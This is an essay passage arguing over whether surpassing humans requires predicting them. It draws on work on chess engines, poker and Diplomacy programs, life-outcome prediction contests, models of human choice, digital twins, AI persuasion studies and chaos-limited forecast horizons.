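Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical definition in "Universal Intelligence" (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

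Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ that the agent might face. V(μ, π) is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Hutter had also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, uses them to predict the results of each possible action, and picks the action with the best prospects. No computer can run AIXI, but it suggests that perfect intelligence would depend heavily on prediction, and some of the environments in the sum contain people.

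These theories make it likely that a far more intelligent machine would predict people better than we do, but they don't imply that it would predict everyone. Legg and Hutter's measure is a sum, so a high score in one environment can make up for a low score in another. Suppose only three environments counted: chess with a weight of 1/2, algebra with 1/4, and guessing the office worker's door with 1/8. A machine that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would total 0.75, while a colleague of hers who scored 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 would total 0.45. The machine would be much more intelligent by this measure, even though the colleague is better at predicting her.

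A parent can usually tell when a four-year-old is bluffing, but she can't predict which crayon he will pick up next. A defender might argue instead that a superintelligence could understand us as the parent understands the child, since it might be as far above us. At most, this would show that it could tell what we are up to, which doesn't require predicting everything we do.

### Yampolskiy's proof and its converse

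Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence might seem to support the requirement premise. He supposes that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof relies on a principle that LessWrong attributes to Vinge, that anyone who can predict an agent is at least as smart as that agent. This principle does not imply that surpassing people requires predicting them. That premise depends on something closer to the converse, that anyone at least as smart as an agent can predict it.

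Yampolskiy's own paper contains a counterexample to the converse. It quotes Arbital, a reference site about AI, on the possibility that an AI less competent than people might still be unpredictable to them, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. The people would then be smarter than the AI and still unable to predict it. (A roulette wheel is a simpler case, since it has no intellect at all.)

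People also surpass one another without being able to predict one another. A physics professor may be much better than her first-year students at nearly every intellectual task and not know which of them will miss Tuesday's lecture. If surpassing one student does not require predicting him, it is hard to see why surpassing all eight billion people would require predicting them, as a defender of the requirement could claim.

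### Winning at chess without foreseeing moves

Chess programs beat every human player without predicting what their opponents will play. An engine such as Stockfish looks for the move whose worst outcome is best. Suppose it can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After A the position is worth 1 or 5 to the engine, depending on her reply, and after B it is worth −2 or 9. The engine plays A, which guarantees it at least 1 and gets it 5 if she misses her best reply. Predicting her isn't necessary for winning, but it could help, because an engine that knew she would miss the best reply to B could play B and get 9.

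In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often chess programs choose the same moves as people. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them into nine bands by player rating, from 1100 to 1900. Each band had 10,000 games, which left roughly 500,000 positions after they removed the opening moves and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left. For each position, they checked whether the program's preferred move matched the person's.

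Stockfish matched 33 to 41 per cent of the human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent. The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from 12 million human games in each band. Maia matched up to 52.9 per cent. It chooses a move without looking ahead. When the researchers added a look-ahead search, which is crucial to Leela's strength, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

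Playing chess well and predicting people's moves seem to be separate abilities that sometimes improve together. The deepest-searching version of Stockfish matched people's moves slightly more often than the other versions, and the strongest version of Leela matched them more often than the weaker ones. But the strongest versions of Stockfish did so at nearly the same rate, though they differed considerably in playing strength. The engines chose the moves they rated best rather than trying to predict a person's move, so their scores don't rule out that a strong program could learn to predict people.

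Later programs have improved on Maia. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a single program that adjusts to the skill of both players. In the paper's test, it matched 53.3 per cent of human players' moves on average, against 51.4 for the best original version of Maia, 44.5 for the best version of Leela and 40.4 for the best version of Stockfish. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a way to adapt such a program to a player from as few as 20 of that player's games, which raised its accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points.

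*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) applies one network design to both predicting human moves and playing strong chess. With this design, Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of human moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0 per cent. In Leela, the design added more than 100 points to the engine's rating and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. This is the best evidence from chess that the two abilities go together, but each needed its own training. Maia-3 learned from human games, and the new Leela network learned from games that an earlier Leela had played against itself.

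The most recent of these experiments, reported in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026), gave a program access to the players' clocks. Under Maia-3's test conditions, it matched 57.9 per cent of moves, compared with 57.5 per cent for Maia-3. The gap widened to almost five percentage points when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. People blundered in 11.6 per cent of such positions, a smaller program with access to the clock in 11.4 per cent, and a nearly identical program without the clock in only 9.5 per cent. The program without the clock was a worse model of people partly because it blundered less often than they did.

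The chess results also suggest that being much better than people at something doesn't make them easy to predict. *Matilda* (2026), a paper about chess programs that use models of human play, reports that Maia-3 correctly predicted 52.1 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 61.2 per cent by those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58.0 per cent by those rated above 2800. A modern engine would beat a beginner in every game, yet the beginner's moves are harder to predict than a master's, probably in part because most positions offer only a few good moves but many bad ones.

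### Poker and diplomacy

Libratus is a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. This result is a counterexample to a defender's possible view that prediction matters more in games where people hide things and bluff than in chess, where players can see the whole board.

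Brown and Sandholm explained in "Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker" (2018) that Libratus aimed for an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an exact equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if the two take each seat equally often. Libratus computed an approximate strategy for a simplified version of poker before the match and worked out finer details during play. Each night it also used its professional opponents' bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, but it did not need to forecast what they would do next.

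In matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin, which only breaks even on average. An equilibrium strategy can do better in games where the opponent can make mistakes. Suppose the office worker could also choose to hand the machine a penny. If she did this in one round out of ten, a machine that tossed a coin every round would win an average of 0.1 pennies a round, without predicting when she would do it. Nobody would make such an obvious mistake, but poker is complicated enough that even professionals make subtler ones.

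The equilibrium guarantee does not cover games in which several players form alliances. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private before they move their armies. "Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy" (2022) describes Meta's program Cicero, which used a model of how people play. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than once. Some kinds of success therefore probably depend on predicting people, but Cicero succeeded with imperfect predictions.

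### Mathematics

Many intellectual tasks do not involve predicting people. One is solving the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Tier 4 contains the hardest of these. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by the technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

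Mathematicians wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so the result does not establish that Astra surpasses the best mathematicians. But whether an answer is correct depends only on the mathematics, so a machine could surpass every mathematician without being able to predict which door any person will use.

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, so a defender could object that predicting people is the source of their other abilities. That may be true of their early training, but a model can learn to give probabilities for the next word well enough to become good at mathematics while still predicting poorly what a particular person will do this evening.

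### Three meanings of "surpass"

A machine could succeed at chess, poker and mathematics without surpassing people in general. "Surpass all humans" can mean at least three things, and how much a machine would have to predict depends on which one a defender means.

Surpassing all humans can mean being better than each person overall. This requires combining different abilities into a total, as Legg and Hutter do, or as an examiner does when adding up marks. A machine could then surpass everyone and still be a worse judge of character than many people, as long as it was far enough ahead in other abilities. In this sense of "surpass", the premise that surpassing people requires predicting them is false.

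A more demanding meaning is being better than the best person in every field, which is close to Good's definition. The machine would then only have to predict people better than the best human judge of character does. If that judge could predict the office worker's choice of door on 75 per cent of evenings, it would be enough for the machine to predict it on 76 per cent.

"Surpass all humans" can also mean surpassing humanity combined. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, argue that programs have not achieved this even at chess or Go. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but people keep building better programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero appeared within two years of AlphaGo and beat it by 100 games to 0. Maguire and colleagues infer that humanity as a whole must know something about Go that the current best program does not.

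The designers of AlphaGo Zero knew a better way to train a program, which is different from knowing better moves. Nobody had built AlphaGo to design programs, so people were unsurprisingly better at that. They would lose this advantage to a machine that could also design better programs than they can. To surpass humanity combined at prediction, a machine would have to predict each person better than her friends, colleagues and doctors could by pooling what they know. That would be very difficult, but a machine that did it could still often be wrong.

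Maguire and colleagues also doubt that any test could establish that a machine matches human abilities. Suppose an observer asks a sealed device a finite number of questions and concludes that it always answers correctly. He would draw the same conclusion about another device that gave the same answers but would answer some other question wrongly. This is true, but a machine could surpass people even if no one could prove it. The same limit applies to tests of people, since seeing the office worker use the left door on a thousand evenings does not prove that the worker will always use it.

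If humanity's achievements include everything its machines do, no machine can ever surpass humanity. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a paper dated 1 April, which gives seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans. One is that a machine and a human together will always be larger than the machine alone. Another is that the human body is too complex for anyone to understand how it grows. They also argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because there are many ways to measure size, and that people can become as tall as they like by standing on one another's shoulders. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

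Machines larger than people exist, so each of these arguments must contain a mistake, and a similar argument about intelligence may contain the same one. The argument from prediction can also be parodied. A machine larger than every human would have room inside it for every human; no machine has room for eight billion people; so no machine is larger than every human. The conclusion is false, since an ordinary excavator is larger than any human. The first premise is wrong because a machine can be larger than each person without being able to hold them all.

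A parody cannot prove that the requirement premise is mistaken in the same way. People agree on how to measure height and weight but not intelligence, so the complaint about "human-level largeness" is more reasonable when made about intellect. A defender of the premise can also try to show that intellect, unlike size, involves predicting each person.

### Predicting oneself

The best repair starts from a definition like Good's, on which a machine must be better than the best person in every field. Predicting what the office worker will do is an intellectual task, and the best person at it may be the office worker herself. By one minute to six she has decided to go left and can predict this with near certainty, while a machine that knows only her habits can give it a probability of 70 per cent. To surpass her at this task, the machine would have to do better than near certainty. The same is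 true of everyone else, so a machine that surpassed every person at every task would have to predict eight billion people almost perfectly. This conclusion is very close to the requirement premise, and it doesn't depend on assuming that intelligence is prediction.

One reply is that carrying out an intention is not a feat of intellect. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, and the detective writes down butter, the man's mistake is in what he did and the detective's is in what he wrote.

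The office worker's "I will go left" is like the shopping list, and the machine's forecast is like the detective's record. If she absent-mindedly goes right, she has failed to do what she intended, while the machine has made a wrong prediction. She can also make her statement true by going left to keep her word, even in heavy rain, which the machine cannot do for her.

A three-year-old who says "I'm going to jump" and then jumps has predicted that jump better than any psychologist could, but this doesn't show that her intellect rivals a psychologist's. Even a one-line program can print "I will now print 7" and then print 7. If predicting one's own actions counted as a field of intellect, hardly anyone would surpass anyone else in every field, and the machine being compared with humans would likewise beat all of us at predicting its own next output.

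The reply works for simple choices that a person has already made, but not for every prediction people make about themselves. Suppose someone asks the office worker whether she will still be in her job in two years, or whether she will keep up her new habit of walking home. She has to weigh evidence about herself and may well misjudge it, so this is an intellectual task. Her intentions also guarantee much less than they do for simple choices. A colleague who has seen her abandon three earlier resolutions might predict better than she does, and so might a machine. Psychologists have compared people's predictions about themselves with other people's predictions about them, so any advantage she has can be measured.

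A person may also know things that nobody else does, such as a dentist's appointment she has not mentioned to anyone. This helps her predict where she will go, but it is an advantage in information rather than intellect. Someone who has peeked at a playing card can name it more reliably than a genius who has not. A machine with access to her diary would know about the appointment too.

Good was interested in a machine that could design better machines, and it would not need to predict a three-year-old's jumps to do so. A defender could still insist that his wording covers every intellectual activity, whatever the reason for a person's success at it. A machine that outdid everyone at science, strategy and engineering would then not be ultraintelligent, because the child could beat it at predicting her own jumps.

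## How well people can be predicted in practice

Researchers have tested how well computers predict people's school grades, survey answers and choices in experiments. The results bear on the limit premise, that no computer can model and predict all people. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the computer is predicting a group's total, one person's habits or one person's next act.

### Groups, habits and single acts

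Suppose 1,000 people work in the office worker's building, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of leaving by the left door. A forecaster who predicts every evening that between 670 and 730 of them will go left will be right on about 96 evenings in 100. (The expected number is 700, and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread around it, is √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 14.5.) If he also has to predict which door each person will use, his best strategy is to say "left" for everybody, and he will be wrong about roughly 300 people every evening.

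The total is easy to predict because unusual choices in one direction mostly cancel out those in the other. The forecaster needs to know the average rate, which he could get from a small poll, but nothing about any particular person. This works only if people choose independently. If a burst pipe closes the left door, everyone who would have used it changes at once, and his forecast is off by 700.

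A person's habits are fairly easy to predict from a record of her behaviour, as long as that behaviour doesn't change. If an office worker leaves by the left door on 70 per cent of evenings, an observer can predict that she will use it between 160 and 190 times over 250 working evenings, with about a 97 per cent chance of being right. Her choice on a single evening is much harder to predict, because there are no other evenings to average out the variation. To be right more than 70 per cent of the time, the observer has to know what is different about that evening, such as a friend waiting outside the other door.

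### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict how these families' lives turned out. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

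The score was

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is what happened to family i, ŷᵢ is the forecast, and ȳ is the average among the families whose outcomes the entrants had seen. Predicting that average for everyone scores about 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Of 160 teams, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even for grades, this made the typical error only about 10 per cent smaller than that of someone who predicted the average for every child. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams.

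The share of correct forecasts can mislead when an outcome is rare, as eviction is. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the contest's training data as 6 per cent. A forecaster who said "no eviction" for everyone would therefore be correct for about 94 per cent of families but miss every eviction. One who gave every family a 6 per cent chance would have a Brier score of about 0.056, and an R² of 0.05 would improve that only to about 0.054.

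The contest took place in 2017, before today's language models, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best current program would do. But better technique might not have helped much. The teams used varied methods and still produced similar forecasts, and there were a few families whose outcomes no team predicted well.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They divide a forecaster's expected squared error into two parts:

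E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here X is the data about a person, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the forecast. The "irreducible error", E[Var(Y | X)], measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. The rest is "learning error", which arises when the forecast differs from the true average outcome for those people. For the office worker, a forecast of 70 per cent for the left door has an error of 0.21, all of it irreducible. A forecast of 100 per cent would add 0.09 of learning error.

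The interviews revealed many causes of irreducible error. A boy called Charles had a grade average of 1.75 out of 4, although the best program had predicted 3.15. During the term used to measure his grades, he attended an online school from the family basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs, and his grades recovered. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour, whose help was not recorded in the data, had got her ready for school every morning during a difficult time.

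"Irreducible" here means only that nobody can reduce the error without changing the task, for example by collecting other data. If the office worker goes right exactly when it rains, a forecaster who looks out of the window can remove the whole 0.21 error. Someone could also have recorded Lola's neighbour, but not Charles's term in the basement when he was nine.

More variables also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A forecaster therefore can't just look up what happened to earlier people with the same record, and has to guess which differences matter.

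### Choices in psychology experiments

Programs do better at predicting what people will do in the next few seconds of an experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out the experiments in ordinary language and trained Llama, an existing language model, on them to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. They named the trained model Centaur.

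Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Its predictions were scored by taking −ln p for each choice, where p is the probability the program had given that choice, and averaging over all choices. Lower scores on this measure, the negative log-likelihood, are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. These scores mean that the programs gave the choices people actually made a geometric average probability of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent, respectively.

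Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments unlike those it had trained on. In one, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown pay-offs, and Centaur assigned an average probability of about 66 per cent to the choices they made, compared with 54 per cent for Llama. In a set of logical reasoning problems, Centaur's average was only about 19 per cent, still above Llama's 15.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by understanding what they are doing. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, but removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to choose "J". Centaur did worse but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it beat those models even when it was given only the earlier choices. Liu and Ding infer that it relies on superficial patterns,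 such as whether people tend to repeat their last response.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a program works as people do. These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of cognition. But the limit premise is about prediction, and a machine can predict people without understanding them, as Shannon's relay machine did when it beat them at matching pennies.

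Liu and Ding's result matters for prediction in one respect. People who had actually been ordered to choose "J" would mostly have obeyed, so a program that ignored the order would have predicted their choices badly, even if it did well on the original experiments.

### Simulating particular people

Centaur was trained on other people's data and given only a short record of each person it predicted. A "digital twin" is a program meant to answer as a particular person would, usually a language model given a lot of information about them. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of about a thousand Americans from two-hour interviews. They compared the twins' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, with the people's own, and had the people answer again two weeks later.

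People do not always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. If the office worker repeated 80 per cent of her answers and her twin matched 68.8 per cent of them, the twin would score 0.86. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the twins' average survey score as 0.83 with interviews alone and 0.86 with other survey answers added. Programs given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money.

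Scores on this scale can exceed 1. The office worker's choices on two evenings agree only 58 per cent of the time, but a forecaster who always says "left" is right 70 per cent of the time, which gives the forecaster a score of 0.70 / 0.58, or about 1.2. A twin could therefore match a person's answers better than she does herself and still often be wrong.

Later studies have used a larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four surveys. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original digital twins (simulations of each person by a language model) had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, or 87.7 per cent of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Choosing the right facts about a person seems to help. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small language model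 exactly matched 57.3 per cent of answers when given the whole survey record and 62.3 per cent when given a learned selection of relevant answers. A second round of the survey gave a similar gain.

These scores look less impressive when compared with those of a forecaster who knows little about the person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with a full personal record had an accuracy of 0.748 on questions unlike those in the record, barely above the 0.746 of twins with only demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629, because the measure gives credit for near misses. Park's interviews had added more, perhaps because talking about one's life reveals many of the attitudes that the General Social Survey covers.

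A low average error can also hide a failure to tell people apart. Suppose nine people in ten score 3 on a personality scale from 1 to 5, and the tenth scores 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of only 0.2, but it misses the one unusual person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests in which language models estimated people's personality scores from their writing. Many of the models gave similar estimates for everyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

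Similar caution applies to *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), which describes digital twins of people who do small online jobs. Over 3,784 answers on a seven-point scale, the twins' average error was 1.22 points. Guessing the midpoint every time would give an average error of about 1.71 if the true answers were evenly spread, but it might do as well as the twins if the answers were bunched in the middle. More encouragingly, the error fell to 0.97 on the half of the answers about which the program was most confident. A forecaster that deals in probabilities benefits from knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

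### People's predictions about themselves

Some evidence suggests that people do not always know best what they will do. In "Feeling 'Holier Than Thou'" (2000), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale. Although 83 per cent said they would, only 43 per cent did, so at least 40 per cent were wrong about themselves. The students guessed that 56 per cent of other students would buy one, which was much closer to the actual figure.

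In "Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships" (1999), Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross compared students' forecasts of how long their relationships would last with forecasts by their parents and roommates. The students were more confident, but their parents and roommates tended to be more accurate. Yet the students' ratings of the quality of the relationship were better predictors of whether it would last than the observers' ratings were, so the students seem to have known the relevant facts and drawn the wrong conclusion.

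In "Knowing Me, Knowing You" (2008), Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people and their friends and relatives rate how often those people did various everyday things, then compared the ratings with recordings from four days of the people's lives. The friends and relatives were about as accurate as the people themselves, and each group often knew something the other did not.

Computers can also compete with friends at judging personality. In "Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans" (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell estimated volunteers' personality scores from the Facebook pages the volunteers had "liked". The estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own questionnaires, against 0.49 for a friend's estimates. This comparison could not show a computer beating the volunteers themselves, because it treated their answers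 as the truth. But the computer's estimates also predicted some outside facts, such as substance use, better than the volunteers' own scores did. "Large language models predict cognition and education" compares a program's predictions, made from essays by Britons born in 1958, with predictions from expert assessments and genetic data, and finds the program's about as good or better.

These results weaken the idea that a machine could never match the office worker at predicting herself. They do not cover simple acts she has already decided on, where she has an obvious advantage. A useful study would compare how well people, their friends and current language models predict what those people will do next.

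### New situations

A forecaster may have a long record of someone's behaviour and still not know what that person will do when circumstances change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer can infer about an AI system when its environment changes. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world, that it picks the decision with the best expected result according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the familiar environment.

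In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors plan to give every patient a second drug that changes blood pressure, and 40 per cent of the patients already have the blood pressure it produces. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, so the observer can't tell what the system predicts. It may predict that A will work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the system might choose either treatment.

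If z is the new condition and the treatment doesn't affect how often z occurs, the observer can rule out B when

P(z and success with A) > P(z and success with B) + P(not z).

Here 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the observer cannot. If 90 per cent of patients already had the new blood pressure, he could, because 0.9 is more than 0.45 + 0.1. The more the new situation resembles the old one, the more the observer can learn from past behaviour. Watching the system in several environments also helps. But if the system learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea how, he cannot rule out any decision.

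The limit also applies to people, at least when a forecaster has only their behaviour to go on. Suppose the office worker has always gone left, which is both the shortest way to her train and the way her friends go. If the station moves to the right, her past choices are consistent with her going either way. People also misjudge the effects of what they do and do not always choose what they think best, so a forecaster can assume less about them than about Bellot and colleagues' ideal system. For the same reason, the more hopeful half of the result does not apply to people, because a person might still make a decision that would be wrong for an ideal system.

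The theorem makes Landgrebe and Smith's worry about learning from past data more precise, but it does not prove that people can't be predicted. It leaves out evidence the forecaster could get by asking the office worker why she goes left, or by finding out what other commuters did when their stations moved. It also concerns what an observer can rule out with certainty, and an observer who lacks certainty could still estimate the odds well.

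### Changing minds without foreseeing replies

A machine might influence people without being able to predict each of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026). In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a language model or a human persuader about it, and then rated it again. The results below are in points on that scale, compared with a non-political chat.

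| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

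The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote rather than from predicting individuals. The instructions gave every model the same general strategy of providing a lot of information. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models could adapt to what people wrote, so they may have made some predictions, but these did not need to be exact.

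Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Someone who sent the AI to talk to 1,000 similar opponents could expect to win over about 480 of them without knowing which. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, they found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

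### The limit premise in its exact and probabilistic forms

No program in these studies comes close to predicting everything that every person does, so the limit premise looks safe if it is about exact prediction. Cases like that of Charles are better evidence for it than the low scores, which a later program might improve, because they show that predicting one person exactly soon requires predicting the people around them exactly. To predict Charles's grades from what he was like at nine, a machine would have had to foresee that he would move to the basement, and when his mother would put a stop to it.

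The premise is much weaker if it is about probabilistic prediction. Centaur and Park's twins are counterexamples to the claim that no computer can forecast strangers better than chance, or better than it could from their age and sex alone. These forecasts, too, were kept from the people they were about, so the results do not extend to people who might react to a forecast.

A defender can set a higher standard, such as forecasting evictions and layoffs much more accurately than by guessing the average rate. No team in the 2017 contest met that standard, but the human experts who know these families might not meet it either.

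## Whether limits on prediction rule out a singularity

A defender of the argument from prediction could drop the claim about people and argue about the future in general. If the world is so hard to predict that extra intellect soon stops helping, machines cannot get far ahead of us, and a singularity will not happen. This version does not depend on contrarians or Wolpert's theorems about self-prediction. Its main support is chaos, the exponential growth of small errors.

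### How slowly a forecast horizon grows

The forecast horizon of a system is the time beyond which a prediction of it is no better than a guess. Curry Guinn, who wrote *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, measured how it grows with better information. He imagined an object whose position x, in metres, changes once a second by the rule

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

An object that starts at 0.5 is at −1.65 a second later and at about 0.82 a second after that, and it keeps jumping around between −2 and 2 without ever repeating its path. The rule is not random, but if an observer misjudges the starting point by one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), the forecast is useless after 49 seconds, which Guinn defined as being wrong by more than 50 per cent. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the useful forecast only to 74 seconds.

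A little algebra explains why. If the forecast is wrong by a small amount ε, the next forecast is (x + ε)² − 1.9, which differs from the true position by 2xε + ε². Each second therefore multiplies the error by about 2x. The error grows when the object is more than half a metre from zero and shrinks when it is closer. On average it grows, by some factor g per second, so an initial error ε₀ becomes about ε₀gᵗ after t seconds. If the forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, the horizon T satisfies ε₀gᵀ = Δ, which gives

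T = ln(Δ/ε₀) / ln g.

Measuring k times more precisely adds ln k / ln g seconds to the horizon, however long it already was. In Guinn's example, a factor of a million added 25 seconds, so each factor of ten adds just over four seconds, and g is about 1.74. The formula also fits his most extreme case, which takes the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the limit of any possible measurement. That is 10²⁵ times finer than an ångström, so it should add about 104 seconds to the original 49, giving a horizon of about 153 seconds. Guinn found 154 seconds, or 3.14 times the original horizon.

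He got a similar result for three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Improving the precision from an ångström to 10⁻³⁵ metres extended the prediction horizon from 1,865 seconds to 10,394. He also cites weather research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, whatever the data. According to Heninger and Johnson, today's simulations do worse after about 10 days than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. If both figures are right, even a superintelligence could forecast local weather only five or six days further ahead than we can.

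The mathematics is sound, but whether the gain is "modest" depends on how precisely the forecaster could measure to begin with. By the same formula, someone who measures to the nearest millimetre has a horizon of about 20 seconds, so moving to ångströms more than doubles it. The horizon also doesn't show how much more accurate the forecasts within it become. Forty seconds ahead, the observer with the ångström error may be wrong by tens of centimetres, while one who measures a million times more precisely is wrong by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

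Nobody knows the value of g for a person. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some circumstances and quite regularly in others, and that researchers have not settled whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale disturbances. If it does, there is a limit to how far ahead any machine can predict what the office worker will be thinking at six o'clock. Her habit of going left on 70 per cent of evenings could still last for years. Even in Guinn's example, an observer with very poor instruments can predict that the object will always be between −2 and 2.

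Chaos might also block one way of building an intelligent machine, which is to copy a brain. Heninger and Johnson point out that engineers would hope to describe each neuron with a few variables. If a neuron amplifies small disturbances irregularly enough, a few variables can't describe it, and the engineers would have to model its proteins, or possibly its atoms. This would make copying a brain much harder, though engineers may not need to copy one to build an intelligent machine.

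### Diminishing returns in chess

Guinn's second argument concerns choices that branch. The number of possible continuations of a chess game multiplies with every move, so a computer needs exponentially more work to look a little further ahead. To see what the extra work achieves, he had Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. He then had the program choose the next move in each game under different limits on how many positions it could examine. He compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions, about 17 billion, which took roughly four hours.

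The program was no more likely to choose the same move as the long search after examining 2³⁰ positions (about a billion) than after 2²³ (about eight million). Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling of the number examined changed its move only about 5 per cent of the time.

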